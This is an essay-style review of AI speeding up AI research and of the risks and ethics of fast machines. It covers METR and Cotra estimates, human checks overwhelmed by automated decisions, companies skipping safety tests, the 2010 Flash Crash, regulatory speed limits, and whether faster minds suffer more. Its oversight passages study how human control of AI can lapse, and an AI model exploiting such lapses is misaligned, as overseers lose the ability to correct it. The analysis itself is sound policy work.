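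Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that AI companies effectively could not pay more to get faster employees. They can now come close to doing that by spending more on AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the pace of progress more directly. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team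 analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so that

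rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Having ten times the labour is as if each researcher were in a "time warp bubble" and lived through ten days for every day outside.

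The tenfold figure is an inference that depends heavily on the starting estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, squaring that gives a doubling of labour before Cotra's other adjustments. A hundred times as much labour would give ten times the rate of discovery, and the formula puts no ceiling on further gains. Under Amdahl's law, however, if experiments took up half of the original research time, faster thinking could at most double the pace. The two formulas make different assumptions about whether thought can keep substituting for experiments, and If Anyone Builds It and Luuk disagree on the same question.

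Cotra says that naively extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But a year at double the old pace is equally consistent with a one-time speedup and with a cycle that keeps getting shorter, so evidence for a takeoff would be a pace that kept rising.

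In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that these results don't match work inside the AI companies. He calculates that, at a stricter success rate of 80%, extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured in its own research, and 41 times longer than Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the share of research that agents can take over will grow more slowly than their benchmark scores, and much of the work will still proceed at human speed.

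## What risks and moral questions arise when some minds or machines are much faster?

Some of the slow human steps that hold back AI research are people's checks on what machines have done. If everything around these checks speeds up, people may fall behind, cut the checks short or hand them to other machines. Sandberg warns of similar dangers: people can lose control because they cannot track fast change, fast systems can interact in ways that create new risks, and parts of a system can fall out of step, which he calls asynchrony. Competitive pressure can also make speed a threat to safety, and fast decisions may rest on little data. The examples below are not his.

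Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 84 reviewers, or 834 if the system became ten times faster. An organisation with only one reviewer still has a human "in the loop", but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this achieves little unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it and the power to change the outcome. They suggest restricting what a system can do without permission, so that people can concentrate on the decisions with the largest effects.

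Competition makes it tempting to drop checks, because under Amdahl's law the steps that stay slow eventually take up most of the schedule as the others speed up. If a 100-day project includes 10 days of safety testing and everything else becomes 50 times faster, a company that skips the tests finishes in under two days, while a rival that runs them needs nearly twelve.

New risks can also emerge from systems that each obey the law. In *Move Fast and Break Things*, a 2020 article on an Oxford law blog, Chesterman warns that pricing software can have the effect of collusion without anyone intending it. A shop that cuts its prices normally wins customers until its rivals notice. If their software matches the cut within a second, the shop gains nothing and has no reason to cut prices. Prices can then stay high without the kind of agreement between sellers that competition law has traditionally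 targeted.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. This account is from a report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, as excerpted by the trading website TraderPlanet.

An investment firm had set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, worth more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that set its selling rate to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The market was already fragile. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, recalled in his statement *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all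 day and that by mid-afternoon sellers had difficulty finding buyers.

High volume usually means that there are many buyers, so tying sales to volume is a reasonable rule in a calm market. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, so high volume no longer meant many buyers. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 p.m., they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program made its fast decisions from volume alone, so its 9 per cent rule called for roughly 2,400 more sales in response to those trades.

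Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. By 2:45:28, outstanding orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, according to the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, an academic article on high-frequency trading. At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

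The crash also involved asynchrony. ForexLive (2010) reported that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived with delays of 5 to 20 seconds or more. A trader who saw a 20-second-old quote at 2:45:27 was looking at a price from before the 14-second burst of trading began.

CME, the company that runs the futures exchange, objected to the emphasis on one seller. The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the firm was selling. Chilton also concluded that there was no single culprit. That makes the crash a better example of systemic risk, since the selling program followed its rule and the damage came from how other traders' programs reacted.

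### Uneven acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry about a similar mismatch across whole societies. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project then takes three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

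If people sped up along with everything else, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. That leaves people a tenth of the usual time to understand each development, argue about it and agree on a response.

Faster technological change would harm agreement most, because reaching agreement depends on institutions with fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on Pfizer's covid vaccine was almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology moved ten times as fast, that month would contain as much change as ten months do now. Two governments could still be negotiating over a new weapon when a newer one replaced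 it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a great deal, but think human brains and institutional schedules would still hold back good decisions.

A slow institution loses control only if events go ahead without it, however. Nobody could sell the vaccine until the agency authorised it, so the delay cost time, and perhaps lives, but not control. Sienicki and Sienicki make a more general version of this point. They write τ_capability for the typical time between important changes to AI systems in use, and τ_response for the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. Even if

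τ_capability < τ_response,

it does not follow that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control is widening. Existing safeguards may already cover the change, or the developer may hold it back until a response is ready.

Suppose a company upgrades an AI agent every month, but each safety review takes three months. If the agent has permission to read a database but not edit it, a cleverer version still cannot edit it directly. If the company also lets the new version edit records, the old restriction no longer helps, so the missing review matters. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a gap that isn't widening can be dangerous if the safeguards were inadequate to begin with.

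### Decisions that come too soon

Most criticism of automated decisions concerns their input data and the accuracy or fairness of their results. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, argues that the speed of these decisions matters in itself. He imagines an online message in which someone threatens to kill a friend. Later messages may reveal that the friend had just lured the sender to a surprise party. A filter that judges the message as soon as it appears will get this wrong, and faster computing cannot help because the later messages have not been written yet.

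Speed also lets organisations judge people more often. When credit agencies updated scores about once a month, borrowers had some time to notice and fix a problem. Constant updating gives them less chance to make up for a lapse. A system that can judge an act before it is complete can block it instead of punishing it afterwards. For instance, a filter that blocks every copyrighted clip also blocks those whose owners would have welcomed the publicity.

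In some of Susser's examples, privileged people get slower treatment. Facebook gave politicians and celebrities an extra layer of human review before it removed their posts, while ordinary users got quicker and rougher decisions. Some lenders can disable a car remotely as soon as a borrower misses a payment, but they mainly do this to people with poor credit. People facing a judgement may therefore be better off with a slow one, even though faster agents may have the advantage in a market.

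Susser does not think speed is always bad. American defendants have a right to a speedy trial, and software that searches documents quickly may help courts honour it. Legislatures, however, are meant to be slow. He also warns that some time savings are illusory. When social media companies automated the removal of posts, the errors led to so many complaints that the companies had to set up slow appeals processes.

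### Slowing things down

The Flash Crash offers some evidence for deliberate delays. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but feared it would be too short if major news broke. Delays may also backfire if they apply on only one exchange. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that, two weeks after the crash, investigators were considering whether slowdowns on a single exchange had made it worse. This was an early hypothesis, but it is plausible because sellers who meet a delay on one exchange can send their orders to another, where there may be even fewer buyers.

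Chesterman opposes slowing systems down as a general policy. He accepts that artificial delays may be the only way to keep relying on rules designed for human timescales. But delays could destroy what makes fast systems valuable, and he doubts that anyone can hold back processing speed for long. He prefers new rules and institutions, with AI systems helping to investigate breaches and uphold the law.

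The harm a delay does depends on how much the speed mattered. A tenth of a second's delay does investors little harm if speed mainly decides which firm trades first, but the same delay in a car's automatic brakes could kill someone. Using AI to enforce the law would help with the volume of work, but someone would have to supervise the AI.

Governments could also limit how quickly a technology spreads, regardless of how fast it runs. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm scaling up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society. People can learn which it is by using the technology more widely or by waiting. Wider use is risky because the firm cannot reverse it, while waiting delays any benefits. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains disproportionately if things go well or escapes some of the harm if they go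 badly.

Their "adaptive speed limit" caps the scale of the technology at each date. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. It revises the cap as evidence comes in, and the firm may go more slowly without penalty.

A simplified example, which ignores the value of learning more, shows why a ceiling suits this problem. Suppose full deployment brings society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 10 if it is bad, while the firm would gain 20 or lose 10. Society benefits on average only if the chance of a good outcome is above one half, but the firm will deploy if the chance is above one third. If the chance is 40%, a ceiling stops the firm from deploying at an expected loss to society. If the firm has private information that puts the chance at 20%, it will hold back without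 a ceiling, which is also better for society.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows and however strong its taste for risk. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, it is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. They assume the regulator can interpret new evidence in time and enforce the limit, which fast change makes difficult. They leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor them, and suggest that AI may still be some way from needing any.

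### Does a faster mind suffer more?

If a machine mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human one could feel pain, would a minute of its pain count morally as 1,000 minutes? Other authors have debated this question, which is not in Sandberg's abstract.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a conscious em (a brain emulation) that runs a thousand times faster than a human. One second on the clock is about 17 minutes of its subjective time, so it can finish reading the newspaper and send a few emails before a dropped coffee mug lands. A four-year prison sentence would last 4,000 subjective years if measured by the clock, but would be over in a day and a half if measured in subjective time. They also ask whether relieving the em's pain would be more urgent than relieving a human's, since it would suffer for longer during every second of delay.

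They propose, without arguing for it, a principle that would settle such cases. When the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. They also distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of time. For example, a stimulant can make thoughts race, but it probably does little to change the speed of the brain's basic operations.

The usual argument for the principle is that welfare depends on what life is like for the one living it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied the question in animals, argues that a faster mind has more moments of pain in the same event, and that most plausible theories of welfare would count this. Its report estimates a 70% chance that species differ in their experience of time in ways that matter morally.

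In his 2025 philosophy article *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen rejects the principle. He first distinguishes how long a pain feels from how long the sufferer believes it lasted. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective length matters, something in the experience itself must make the pain worse. He looks for it in two theories of what it means for time to feel slow.

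People report after car accidents that time seemed to slow down. According to one theory, this happens when thoughts speed up relative to outside events. Mogensen sees no reason why faster thoughts alone should make a pain worse if its intensity and clock duration are the same.

The other theory treats experience as a series of separate frames, as in a film. This might explain why flies and honeybees can see a light flicker at 200 flashes a second or more, while humans see a steady glow above about 60. A faster mind would have more frames of pain per minute. But Mogensen argues that a mind could have continuous experience. If each unbroken stretch of its consciousness counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second.

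Extra frames might still matter if there are moments of unconsciousness between them. Say each frame of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds. A faster mind could fit more frames into the gaps, but once the gaps were full, the pain would be worse by a factor of only

1 + y/x.

This factor could reach 1,000 only if an ordinary mind were conscious for just a thousandth of its waking life. The pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, so Mogensen concludes that subjective time as such has no weight even on this explanation. The limit applies only if each frame lasts for some time. If frames were instantaneous, we could only count them, and 1,000 times as many might well be 1,000 times as bad.

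Many people find a different argument more persuasive. Imagine scientists record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death, and replay it on computers. Some replays take less than an hour and others take decades. If the replays are conscious, each has the same experiences in the same order, and nothing in those experiences reveals the computer's speed. It seems absurd that the slower replays would suffer more.

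Mogensen replies that calling the copies' experiences indistinguishable requires deciding which moments to compare. Comparing them by the clock makes them look very different, and comparing them by subjective time assumes the answer. Defenders of the argument also can't allow just any pairing. Consider a mind with almost no memory that feels a steady pain for one second, and the same mind feeling it for two. Each moment t of the shorter pain can be paired with moment 2t of the longer one, and no pair differs, yet the longer pain is surely worse. This defeats the argument from indistinguishability, but it doesn't count against subjective time, because the mind runs at the same speed in both cases and so the longer pain is also subjectively longer.

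Another defence of the Simone argument is that every copy performs the same computation, and the standard mathematical description of a computation does not include how long each step takes. Mogensen replies that the description is incomplete, because real experience takes time.

One reply to Mogensen uses brains instead of computers. Two identical brains go through the same physical events, but in one of them everything happens twice as fast. Signals travel at double the speed, and the time between a neuron's firings is halved. The reply is that any plausible theory should imply equal amounts of pain in the two brains, although one is in pain for half as long by the clock. Mogensen's answer about missing time applies here too, but it shows only that the argument is incomplete, not that the slower brain suffers more. He admits that he cannot rule out a better theory of subjective time, and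 says that people who think subjective time matters need to supply one.

The answer may also depend on what welfare is. If welfare means getting what one wants, speed may matter much less. When someone who wants less suffering in the world gets it, thinking twice as fast does not double the benefit to them.

Measuring the duration of pain by clock time also has strange implications. Hanson's slowest ems, which run at a ten-billionth of human speed, would take about 317 years to feel one subjective second of pain. If only clock time counted, that second would be as bad as 317 years of equally intense human pain. This makes clock time hard to accept as the obvious alternative to subjective time. It does not refute Mogensen, who argues only against using subjective time.

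Someone unsure whether to measure pain in subjective time or clock time could weight each view by its probability. If subjective time has a 10% chance of being the right measure and clock time has a 90% chance, a clock minute of pain in a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would count as about 101 minutes on average. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to average across moral theories like this.
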